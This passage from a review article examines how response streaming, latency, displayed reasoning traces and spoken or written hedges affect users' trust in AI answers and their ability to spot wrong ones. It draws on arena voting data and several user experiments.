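where *R* is 1 for a replay and 0 for a fresh answer. The adjustments account for the question, the pair of models, the week and whether each answer could have been a replay. The estimate of *β* was −25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. In other words, showing an answer all at once made it much less likely to win against the same opponent on the same question. When a replay competed directly with a fresh answer, it won only 22% of decisive votes.

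Across 265 stored answers, the same texts won 57% of decisive votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. The comparison was not fully random, because the site always streamed a text before replaying it. But it rules out worse stored answers as the reason replays lost. Replays also still did worse when Chen and colleagues excluded questions whose answers might have gone out of date.

These figures describe only people who chose a winner. About 77% of conversations with a replayable answer ended without a final vote, and many voters declared a tie. Counting each tie as half a win reduced the penalty to 15.9 points, which is still large.

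### What voters held against the replayed text

Visitors could attach labels to their votes. Replays were 21.0 points less likely than fresh answers to be labelled "complete", 12.7 points more likely to be labelled "superficial" and 8.0 points more likely to be labelled "incorrect". The pattern was almost the same when the texts were identical and only their delivery differed. Voters still criticised the substance, calling a text incorrect 7.0 points more often when it appeared at once.

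The visitors may not have believed those criticisms very firmly. The labels were optional, and visitors chose them along with the vote, so some may have disliked an answer overall and then looked for a reason, labeling it "incorrect" without having found a false statement in it.

The side-by-side layout also increased the penalty. When both answers were fresh, 5.6% of them received a thumbs-up. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer, but only 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay. An ordinary chatbot shows one answer at a time, so the smaller drop is probably a better guide to what would happen there, though it is still a loss of about a quarter of the thumbs-up.

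People's preference for text that unfolded has two main explanations. They may have seen the unfolding as work, as people did with Buell and Norton's travel search, and assumed that less effort had gone into the instant answer. Or they may have found gradual text easier to follow than a whole block at once. Two laboratory studies that Chen and colleagues describe fit the idea that the reading experience matters. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) found that people rated the same text slightly higher when it appeared a little faster than average reading speed, which was also the pace they found most comfortable. Jin and Gong (2026) found that people accepted AI responses more readily when they appeared word by word instead of line by line, because they felt more immersed. The advantage was smaller when people needed to understand the content.

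Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these explanations. All participants would see the same answer at the same pace, but half would learn that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model has done. This information should weaken the effect of streaming if streaming helps because it looks like effort, but should make no difference if it helps because the text is easier to read.

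The size of the penalty may differ in other settings. Only repeated questions could trigger a replay, and the ten most common accounted for 62% of the answers in the study. Many were short, such as "What is the capital of France?", and schools and universities use the site heavily. The estimated penalty was 48.1 points for answers above 1,500 characters and 19.1 points for those under 300, but a direct test of whether the penalty grows with answer length was inconclusive.

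### When a streamed answer takes longer

If people like watching an answer unfold, they might like it more when it takes longer. To test this, Chen and colleagues analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA in which both answers were freshly generated. A typical answer took 20 seconds from request to last word.

Long answers take longer to write, and hard questions may produce long answers, so simply comparing fast and slow answers would be misleading. The researchers therefore calculated each answer's slowness, which is the natural logarithm of its total time minus the logarithm expected for that model in that month, given the length of the answer and of any reasoning. An answer that took twice as long as expected has a slowness of about 0.7.

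Even this measure could reflect something about the question. For a stricter test, the researchers used instrumental variables, looking only at the part of an answer's slowness they could predict from how slow the same model was for other visitors that day. That part reflects congestion rather than the visitor's own question. The method assumes that busy days affect visitors only through the wait, which doesn't hold perfectly because models also wrote slightly less reasoning on those days. The results were similar when the researchers handled answer length and reasoning differently.

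Slower answers did not win more votes. In the estimate based on congestion, the 95% interval for the effect of doubling the wait ran from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4, which allows for a small benefit but rules out a large one. Length mattered far more, since answers with about 2.7 times as much text won 13.9 percentage points more often.

Longer waits made visitors less likely to ask a second question. They asked one in 23.1% of conversations, and doubling the wait reduced that chance by about 1.3 percentage points. Very long waits seemed to cause most of the drop. Among the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, the adjusted follow-up rate barely changed. It was 3.6 percentage points lower in the slowest 10%, where the typical wait was 111 seconds.

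The researchers then looked for the same effect in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who let a website record their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. They analysed nearly 4.4 million replies from April 2023 to July 2025, using hourly instead of daily congestion. The median reply took six seconds, and users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. Their estimate implies that a reply taking 12 seconds instead of 6 would lower the chance of another message by about one percentage point.

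The WildChat evidence is less consistent than this average suggests. The congestion effect was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models, but the estimates for GPT-4-class models and for users in the United States were too uncertain to show an effect in either direction. Fewer messages don't always mean a worse experience, because some users stop when they have what they need. But if congestion causes people to stop, some of them probably leave with questions they would otherwise have asked.

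### Why the laboratory and field results differ

The experiments changed different parts of the wait, as the table shows.

| Change in delivery | Opinion of the answer | What users did |
|---|---|---|
| First word after 9 seconds instead of 2 (Tan and colleagues) | Thoughtfulness up 0.33 and usefulness up 0.25 on a seven-point scale; no detectable change in trust | No detectable change in prompting or copying |
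| Answer appears at once instead of streaming (compar:IA) | 25.8 points less likely to win a decisive vote | No detectable change in follow-up questions |
| Streamed answer takes twice as long (compar:IA) | No detectable change in votes | 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question |
| Whole reply takes 12 seconds instead of 6 (WildChat) | No ratings collected | About 1 point less likely to send another message |

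Tan and colleagues delayed the first word and then streamed every answer at the same pace, whereas congestion on compar:IA slowed the writing as well. Most compar:IA answers also took more than nine seconds in total, and the laboratory participants gave no extra credit for waits beyond nine seconds either.

The layout of compar:IA is another reason its votes can't settle the question. The site shows nothing until both models have begun to answer, so a model that starts late delays both answers equally. Any credit people give for an initial pause would go to both answers and cancel out. The laboratory effect could therefore occur with an ordinary chatbot without showing up in compar:IA's votes.

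The difference in behaviour is also easy to explain. Tan and colleagues' participants had to finish three tasks to get paid, whereas website visitors can leave whenever they like. A drop of one or two points would be too small to detect among 240 people, and the main losses on compar:IA came at waits far longer than 20 seconds.

Designers have little reason to add a delay. Slowing the first word from two seconds to nine might make an answer seem a little more thoughtful, but there is no evidence that it increases trust, and longer waits can lead users to ask fewer follow-up questions. Chen and colleagues advise against adding delay for this purpose. There is a stronger case for streaming, although a service that stores answers still has to find a suitable pace for replaying them.

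### Acceptance of wrong answers remains untested

None of these experiments measured whether a delay or streaming makes people accept more wrong answers. Tan and colleagues' tasks, such as writing a slogan, had no single right answer, and the compar:IA data don't show which answers were true. We therefore can't calculate an acceptance gap from either.

Streaming could widen or narrow the gap. If it makes every answer seem more complete and less likely to be wrong, people may accept more answers, both right and wrong, as with the "thinking" display in the invented example. But if gradual text is easier to follow, it may also help readers notice mistakes. An instant answer may even have an advantage if the poor impression it makes leads people to check it.

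Chen and colleagues suggest showing people answers of known accuracy in both formats, then asking how likely a specific claim is to be correct before asking for an overall opinion. Until someone does this, a designer who streams stored answers to make them more appealing won't know whether users understand them better or are just less critical.

### What the replay result means for leaderboards

Arenas use visitors' votes to rank AI models, and people usually read the rankings as a measure of answer quality. The replay result shows that votes also depend on how the website delivers the answers. Suppose two models are equally good, but the site replays a tenth of one model's answers and streams everything else. If the 25.8-point penalty applies, that model's share of decisive votes would fall from 50% to about 47.4%, which could change the order of two closely matched models.

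The risk is greater when replays are unevenly distributed across models. On compar:IA, the replayed answers came from somewhat smaller models, on average, than the other answers the site could have replayed. A ranking that ignored this would have penalised some models more than others for the site's attempt to save money.

If a leaderboard is meant to compare text quality, the simplest solution is to display every answer the same way. Otherwise, the arena should record how it delivered each answer and adjust the scores, as arenas already do for answer length. The public data from compar:IA identify replays, so anyone who builds a ranking from them can leave those votes out. Ordinary differences in streaming time seem less urgent to correct, because they had no detectable effect on votes.

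Some people may instead want a leaderboard to measure the whole experience of using a model. The score should then reflect how long answers take and how they appear, but votes don't capture an important part of this. If two models each take two minutes to answer, a visitor can still choose a winner and then leave without asking anything else. The vote counts as a win for one model, and the delay doesn't affect the score. Chen and colleagues recommend that leaderboards also report how often people ask follow-up questions.

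In October 2026, compar:IA's developers merged a change that lets each answer appear at its own pace. Researchers could use votes cast since then to check whether a stored answer still loses when visitors see it appear as the developers originally intended.

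## Deciding whether to show the model's reasoning

Designers can show, shorten or hide a model's reasoning trace. Unlike a delay or a typing indicator, the trace could help users find mistakes. But it also makes the system look diligent, and users may accept an answer for that reason without checking the steps.

A product that answers the question about the rental deposit could take one of five approaches:

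- It can show only the answer.
- It can show the full trace, including any false starts and repeated checks.
- It can show a summary of the trace.
- It can add a one-sided explanation, which a model writes after the answer to justify it.
- It can add a two-sided explanation, which gives reasons why the answer may be right and reasons why it may be wrong, such as an unusual clause in the lease.

A summary of the trace can look identical on screen to a one-sided explanation, which the model writes when it is instructed to defend the answer. The model will usually follow that instruction even when the answer is wrong.

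### What the main assistants show

OpenAI's guide for developers recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work. According to a copy of the guide that uses the older o4-mini as its example, OpenAI doesn't expose the raw reasoning trace but can provide a summary. ChatGPT users can choose a thinking level as well as a model, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. That setting is itself an effort cue, because someone who has asked for more thinking will probably expect a better answer.

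Palod and colleagues rely on company documents from 2025 to describe Google's and Anthropic's summaries and DeepSeek R1's visible trace. They also describe OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS models, which produce a separate commentary for the user in addition to the trace.

A model can reason without showing a summary. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor confirmed that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned empty summaries when developers requested concise ones, while the "auto" and "detailed" settings still worked. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained of a similar loss in *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*. A software fault would have misled anyone who judged the model's effort by the display.

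### A test of all five options

Palod and colleagues tested all five approaches using DeepSeek R1's answers, with 25 participants in each group. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problems themselves, so they recruited secondary school graduates and took the problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam.

Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the software drew the rest at random. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each group saw either the answer alone or the answer with one addition, which was R1's trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, or an explanation by DeepSeek V3. V3's prompts contained the problem and R1's answer but not the trace.

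In one problem, R1 correctly calculated the value of an integral. Its trace followed a correct step with "But wait: Is that property always valid?" and then proved the step again. The two-sided explanation's case against this answer consisted of mistakes that R1 hadn't made but somebody might, such as getting a sign wrong, which would have led to one of the other multiple-choice options. Such a list could help readers by suggesting what to check, or it could just make them warier of every answer.

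| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap | Responses calling the reasoning helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | Not asked |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 72.4% |

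The last column shows how often participants agreed that the reasoning helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They agreed most often about the one-sided explanation, even though another model had written it without seeing how R1 worked, and least often about R1's own trace.

### Whether traces only persuade

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The trace widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as much as the two-sided explanation did, almost entirely by raising acceptance of right answers. Both groups also judged 60.4% of answers correctly.

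Summaries raised acceptance of right answers by 5.6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 3.2. This contradicts the paper's claim that only the two-sided explanation improved both.

Palod and colleagues emphasize "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Even on this measure, the trace (41.9%) did better than the answer alone (47.3%) and nearly as well as the two-sided explanation (40.9%).

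The trace did, however, make people readier to say yes. In signal detection terms, discrimination (*d′*), the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.16 with the answer alone to 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with the two-sided explanation. The bias towards acceptance (*c*) was stronger with the trace (−0.39) than with the answer alone (−0.18) or the two-sided explanation (−0.19). The trace appears to have helped people judge the answers while also making them more inclined to accept any answer. For wrong answers these effects cancelled out, so people accepted them about as often as they did with the answer alone.

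The results look less favorable when split by whether participants found the trace helpful. Working back from the paper's percentages, people who called a trace helpful had accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, a gap of 5 points. When they called it unhelpful, they had accepted about 53% and 22%, a gap of about 30 points. Participants therefore accepted most answers, right or wrong, when they found the trace helpful, and distinguished between them mainly when they found it unhelpful. The direction of cause and effect is unclear because participants answered the helpfulness question after judging the answer. Someone who had already decided that the answer was wrong may have called the trace unhelpful for that reason.

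If the differences in the table are real, the choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The invented assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. With traces, users would accept about 60 of the right answers and 10.8 of the wrong ones. With two-sided explanations, they would accept about 54 and 9.4. The trace is then better unless accepting a wrong answer is more than about four times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

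### What so small a study can show

The differences may not be real, because each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements. If *H* and *F* are the shares of right and wrong answers accepted, and *n* is the number of judgements behind each, the standard error of the gap is roughly

√[*H*(1 − *H*)/*n* + *F*(1 − *F*)/*n*],

or about 7 percentage points in every group. The trace widened the gap by 14.8 points compared with the answer alone, but the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 34. The interval for the two-sided explanation is almost identical. The gaps for those two groups differ by 0.2 points, and the true difference could be as large as 19 points in either direction.

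The apparent lack of effect on wrong answers is just as uncertain, because the trace could have lowered or raised acceptance of those answers by up to 14 points. Its effect on right answers is the firmest result, with an interval from about 2 to 28 points. All these intervals are only a rough guide because they treat the judgements as independent, although each person made eight and half the problems were shared.

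The experiment therefore can't establish that either traces or two-sided explanations help people discriminate, and the evidence for the two is about equally strong. A repeat with roughly 85 people per group would have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one observed. Distinguishing a trace from a two-sided explanation would take far more people if the true difference were only a few points.

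The results by familiarity are even less certain because the groups are smaller. Among people who said they knew the answer to a problem, 80.0% of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. Among people who said they couldn't solve it, the figures were 46.7% and 58.9%. People who can solve a problem plausibly need no explanation and may be distracted by one. The paper recommends two-sided explanations for people who lack confidence, but those who said they couldn't solve the problem did slightly worse with them (56.7%) than with the trace.

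### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

Two other experiments varied the reasoning itself to test whether people respond to its quality. In *Seeing the reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people checked factual claims with the help of a model's reasoning. The reasoning was correct or incorrect, sounded certain, uncertain or neither, and appeared at once, after a delay or only on request. People trusted the system more and followed its advice more often when the reasoning was correct or sounded certain, and did both less when it sounded uncertain. When and how the reasoning appeared made no significant difference, although a sample of 68 could easily miss a small effect.

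This is encouraging because it suggests that people read the reasoning and didn't just notice it was there. But they also responded to how confident it sounded, which a designer can change with a few words. Confident wording helps users only if it appears mainly with correct reasoning.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined more closely which flaws people notice. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of somebody's behaviour, then a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest to remove an important step, introduce a contradiction or add an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

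| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw added | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details but overlooked about six in ten missing steps. Those who overlooked a flaw agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who had seen sound reasoning. Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to notice a missing step they have to know what should have been there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention.

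Missing steps are also the most common flaw in practice. Park and colleagues found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the unedited reasoning of six models on such scenarios. A second model can't be relied on to catch them. In repeated checks of the edited reasoning, a model identified every contradiction and 95.6% of invented details, but only 28.4% of missing steps. Prompting specifically for omissions raised detection to 90% but also caused false alarms on half of the sound reasoning. Missing steps are a particular concern with summaries, which leave out steps by design, so a user who sees a gap can't tell whether the step was missing from the model's reasoning or only from the summary.

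Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning contained hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", in 47.0% with neutral wording, and in 40.5% with phrases such as "without doubt". Tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust, so a survey would not have shown the difference in reported errors.

The researchers conclude that confident wording makes people scrutinize reasoning less, but these percentages overstate the evidence for that. They average about 46%, while the rates for the three kinds of flawed reasoning average about 58%, so the tone figures must include sound reasoning, where reporting an error is a mistake. Confident wording may have made people less inclined to report any error, real or imagined. But it probably did keep them from noticing some real flaws, since the effect was largest for missing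 steps.

These results also come from people whom the researchers had asked to look for errors, so someone who opens a reasoning pane out of curiosity will probably find fewer. Moral verdicts are harder to check than sums, and participants who agreed with the verdict tended to report fewer flaws in the argument for it.

### Displays that contain no reasoning

In an experiment by Cox and colleagues, a chatbot's thinking pane contained nothing that users could check. The 234 participants described a habit they wanted to change and a recent situation that had upset them, and the chatbot, based on GPT-4o, gave a short suggestion for each. Before the suggestion, one group saw a statement that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic and supportive, another saw that it aimed to give expert guidance, and a control group saw no pane. These statements came from a separate prompt, and all three groups' suggestions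 came from the same prompt, so the "thinking" didn't affect the advice.

Even so, the supportive version of the statements raised the chatbot's warmth rating from 4.01 to 4.71 on a seven-point scale. The expert version raised the score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Neither version reliably changed ratings of competence, respect or the desire to use the chatbot again.

One participant in the expert group described feeling guilty about not spending enough time with their parents. The plan shown in the pane was to offer "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies", but the chatbot then suggested setting aside regular time for calls and visits, without naming a study. Another participant said the display had "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", and others said the professional tone made them more willing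 to follow the advice. These participants treated what the chatbot said it would do as evidence about the advice it gave.

Some people reacted badly, including one who was annoyed by the wait and another who had expected a much more personal answer after the sympathetic preamble. The control group had neither the pane nor the five-second wait, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from that of the delay. It also included no deliberately bad advice. The experiment is useful to designers as a warning that a thinking display can raise trust even when it contains no reasoning.

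### Reformatting the reasoning

A full trace is often too long to be very useful. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis in which a small version of DeepSeek R1 averaged more than 15,000 tokens per mathematical question, which would take well over half an hour to read. They built a tool that divides a trace into labelled phases, summarises each one and lets the reader open the original text. In a test with 18 people, two versions of this display helped participants understand the model's strategy better, and with less effort, than the raw trace did. But people may understand a strategy without noticing that it has failed, and three experiments from 2026 suggest that a format can be easier to use without helping people find errors.

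*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a format that presents solutions to mathematical word problems as self-contained steps. Each step stated its goal and assumptions, and users could click to see which earlier steps it depended on. Eighty participants each checked four solutions, two of them wrong, either in this format or as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The new format scored higher for ease of use (6.09 compared with 5.69 out of 7) and usefulness (5.83 compared with 5.43), but participants who used it judged only 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary reasoning.

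That difference could be due to chance, but another result is consistent with it. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format recognised at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 with the ordinary one. The restructured solutions were about three times as long because every step repeated the information it needed. The extra reading may have cancelled out any benefit from the clearer structure.

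*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for showing a model's reasoning, with 50 participants. All the final answers were correct, but the researchers inserted a false premise or a wrong calculation into some of the reasoning and asked participants to find it.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Errors located correctly | False alarms on sound reasoning |
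|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer with little reasoning | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Reasoning behind the majority answer of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Plain steps did best on both measures of accuracy, but slightly more people preferred a plan followed by a solution. Lim and colleagues stress that the more structured formats had a higher rate of false alarms, but this difference rests on very few cases. A rate of 7.7% is consistent with two false alarms out of 26, and 20.8% with five out of 24. The advantage of plain steps in locating errors is more convincing, since their rate of 95.5% is consistent with 21 out of 22, while the rate for the format with a plan was little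 more than 50%. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, which may have made an error in one of them stand out.

The largest of the three experiments shows that the best format depends on the task. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned a model's reasoning into an argument map, a diagram in which lines connect each conclusion to the statements that support or contradict it. They compared the map with text of the same content in a test with 204 people. Participants attempted each of 15 puzzles, saw the model's reasoning, and then gave a final answer. The reasoning led to a wrong answer for five of the puzzles.

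On verbal puzzles, people who saw the map followed wrong reasoning 14.4 percentage points less often than those who read the text. The benefit came from hard questions, where the difference was 19.9 points. On visual puzzles, where people completed a pattern of shapes, the map made them 18.6 points more likely to reject correct reasoning and 23.3 points less likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one.

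Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the map matched the structure of a verbal argument, so readers could follow it link by link. For visual puzzles, the map turned shapes into abstract statements, which people had to keep checking against the picture. Several participants asked for highlights on the picture itself.

People rated the map less satisfying than the text on verbal puzzles, where the map protected them from errors, and more satisfying on visual puzzles, where it did harm. Together with the other two experiments, this is a strong reason not to choose a reasoning display by asking users which one they like.

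### When users can check a trace

A trace works as evidence when users can check its steps against something else. In the deposit example, a useful step would quote the lease's clause on wear and tear, so that the tenant could check the quote against the lease and catch an invented clause without knowing any law. In an earlier experiment that Palod and colleagues cite, Sunnie Kim and others similarly found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

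Users can check a calculation or a quoted clause this way whether or not the trace reflects what the model actually computed. But they need to know enough to follow each step, and the reasoning has to be short enough that they will read it. Even then, they may not notice that something is missing, such as a local rule the model never considered.

When users can't read a reasoning trace, can't follow it or have nothing to compare it with, they can take it only as a sign of effort. This would be true for most people of fifteen thousand tokens of algebra, or of a statement that reliable sources will be consulted, with none named. Such a trace may reassure users, but it won't help them spot a wrong answer.

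On current evidence, the best choice for most products is to show a few plain steps with links to supporting material, and to offer the full trace on request. A two-sided explanation is worth testing where wrong answers have serious consequences, because users who saw one accepted wrong answers least often in the only experiment that compared all five options. If users can't realistically check the reasoning, showing only the answer avoids giving them an unjustified reason to accept it.

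A designer can test whether displayed reasoning helps users judge answers or only gives an impression of work. One group sees the real reasoning, a second sees placeholder text of the same length and style that has no bearing on whether the answer is correct, and a third sees only the answer. Some of the answers are wrong. If the placeholder raises acceptance as much as the real reasoning does, and the difference between how often users accept correct and wrong answers is no larger with the real reasoning than with the placeholder, users are responding to the appearance of work.

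## Expressing hesitation in words and in speech

An assistant can also express doubt in the answer itself. When asked about the rental deposit, a voice assistant might reply, "Um, no, the landlord can't keep it," and a chatbot might write, "I'm not sure, but it seems the landlord can't keep it." The chatbot's hedge states the doubt outright, while listeners have to infer it from the "um," using habits learned from talking to people.

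### How listeners judge what a speaker knows

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, studied these habits in three experiments with general knowledge questions. In the first, people answered aloud, reported how strongly they felt they knew each answer, and took a test on recognising the right answers. In the second, other people listened to the replies and judged how well the speaker seemed to know the answer.

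When a speaker gave an answer, listeners thought the speaker knew less if the answer came after a longer pause or had the rising intonation of a question. When a speaker gave no answer, a longer pause made listeners think the speaker knew more. In the third experiment, the researchers edited the recordings so that replies came after either one or five seconds, and the longer pause had the same two effects. Both effects were stronger when the speaker filled the pause with "um" or "uh" than when the pause was silent, but it made no difference which sound the speaker used.

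The reversal makes sense if listeners take a pause as a sign that the speaker is searching their memory. A long search suggests a weak memory when it ends in an answer, but suggests that there was something to find when it ends in "I don't know". An assistant that takes twenty seconds to report that it can't find a rule might seem to have almost found it, even if the request spent most of that time in a queue. Nobody seems to have tested this with a chatbot.

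*Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu, 2023) reports that some researchers see "um" as a by-product of mental effort and others as a deliberate signal to the listener, and that there is evidence for both. Neither explanation applies to a voice assistant whose designer has inserted an "um" for effect. Even between people, "um" doesn't always mean that the speaker lacks knowledge. In an example the review takes from Brennan and Williams, someone asks to borrow a book and hears "um" before "all right", which suggests reluctance.

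### Where the "uh" falls

Listeners hear doubt in computer-generated voices too. For *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022) synthesised eight sentences, including "I think that's the more accurate version". They made versions of each sentence with no filler, with an "uh" at the start, and with an "uh" in the middle, as in "the more uh, accurate version". They also varied pitch and speed, for a total of 216 recordings. They then analysed ratings from 34 listeners on a scale from very hesitant to very confident.

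The voice sounded most confident without a filler and least confident with one in the middle of the sentence. A slower pace and a higher pitch also made it sound more hesitant, but the filler had the largest effect. A filler at the start may sound like someone getting ready to speak, while one just before "accurate" draws attention to that word. By the same reasoning, "the landlord has, uh, thirty days to return it" would probably make a tenant doubt the number of days. But these listeners rated only how the voice sounded, and every sentence began with "I think", already a mild hedge.

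### When an "um" does not sound like doubt

Listeners judge hesitant speech less harshly when they have another explanation for it. In *Pardon my disfluency* (Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely, 2023), 20 people listened to synthetic speakers giving short lectures or outdoor instructions. Speakers who said "um" sounded less confident, and listeners were less willing to rely on them to teach something new. However, saying "um" did not reliably lower ratings of the speakers' general competence.

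A second experiment, with 32 people, used repeated words instead of fillers. Listeners rated the speaker's competence at an average of 5.69 out of 7 after a fluent lecture and 3.38 after one with eight repetitions, several in unusual places. When the speaker began by apologising for being anxious, the averages were 5.13 for the fluent lecture and 4.81 for the one with repetitions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Listeners apparently blamed the repetitions on nerves, even though the speaker was a machine.

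In another experiment, an "um" even seemed to help. Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, analysed ratings from 56 people who played an online game with a speech agent. The player and the agent took turns describing pictures of objects for the other to pick out. The agent either spoke fluently or began with "uh" or "um". Before the game, players rated both versions about equally competent and dependable. Afterwards, only the fluent agent's ratings had fallen.

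The agent only named everyday objects, such as items in a line drawing, so an "um" had little to cast doubt on. Players also never learned whether they had picked the right object. It is less clear why players' opinion of the fluent agent fell. Perhaps its smooth speech raised expectations that the repetitive game did not meet. Designers often add fillers to make a voice sound natural, but in this experiment fillers had no detectable effect on how human-like the agent seemed.

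Together, these experiments suggest that listeners are most likely to hear doubt in an "um" when it comes just before a factual claim and nothing else explains it. They are less likely to hear doubt when the speaker seems nervous, is looking for a word or is starting a turn. Dinkar and colleagues describe experiments in which an "uh" led listeners to expect something hard to describe, which is a problem with wording rather than facts. Similarly, the virtual characters that said "Hmm, let's see" while preparing a reply did not seem less competent. A designer who wants fillers only to make speech sound natural should therefore keep them away from dates, amounts and names.

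### Hesitant voices and decisions

An impression of doubt doesn't necessarily change what people do. In *From Delays to Densities*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) asked people to run an imaginary road maintenance company. On each of 12 nights, they received a temperature forecast as speech, text or a chart, then decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and untreated roads that froze cost $3,000, so salting was cheaper on average when the chance of freezing was above one third.

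The hesitant spoken forecasts used hedges such as "might" and "could". The voice also paused for 0.2 seconds before numbers, spoke the numbers and hedges more slowly, and lowered its pitch slightly. In the first experiment, with 109 people, the hesitation had no detectable effect on decisions, confidence or trust. The second experiment varied the wording and delivery separately across five spoken versions, one of which ended with question-like intonation. Among the 128 people in its speech group, the researchers again detected no difference between the versions.

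In the first experiment, people trusted spoken forecasts more than written ones or charts, and those who heard forecasts took more risks than those who saw charts. The extra risk-taking didn't recur in the second experiment, but people still trusted spoken forecasts more than charts. Hearing uncertain information may therefore make people trust it more without helping them use it.

The hesitation may not have mattered because the forecasts already included the odds, such as a 50% chance that the temperature would fall within a certain range. Listeners normally take an "um" or a slow delivery as a sign of how sure the speaker is, but here the uncertainty was in the weather. A forecaster can be quite sure that there is a 40% chance of ice. An assistant with a meaningful probability to report should state the number rather than hint at it with a hesitant voice.

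### "I'm not sure, but"

Written hedges vary greatly in strength. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with each of many opening phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All four percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for that.

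Hedges have a weaker effect when a full answer follows them. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and unusually large experiment in which 404 American adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, while the other three saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources. Everyone could search the web. The AI was wrong on four of the eight questions.

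One of the three AI groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half the answers began with one, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

People agreed with 80.9% of the AI's answers when it never hedged, 77.6% when it sometimes hedged impersonally and 74.8% when it sometimes hedged in the first person. Only the first-person group differed reliably from the group that saw no hedges. The first-person group also answered 72.8% of questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges. But the group without AI had the highest accuracy, 74.2%, because this AI was wrong half the time.

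The table separates right answers from wrong ones. It counts an answer as accepted when the person's final answer matched the AI's.

| Group and answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw a hedge | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
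| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

People accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw a hedge, but they still accepted about half. The AI did not cause all of that agreement, since people who never saw its wrong answers gave the same answers 35.3% of the time.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The two groups' overall rates of agreement did not differ reliably, and within each group the impersonal hedge lowered agreement more.

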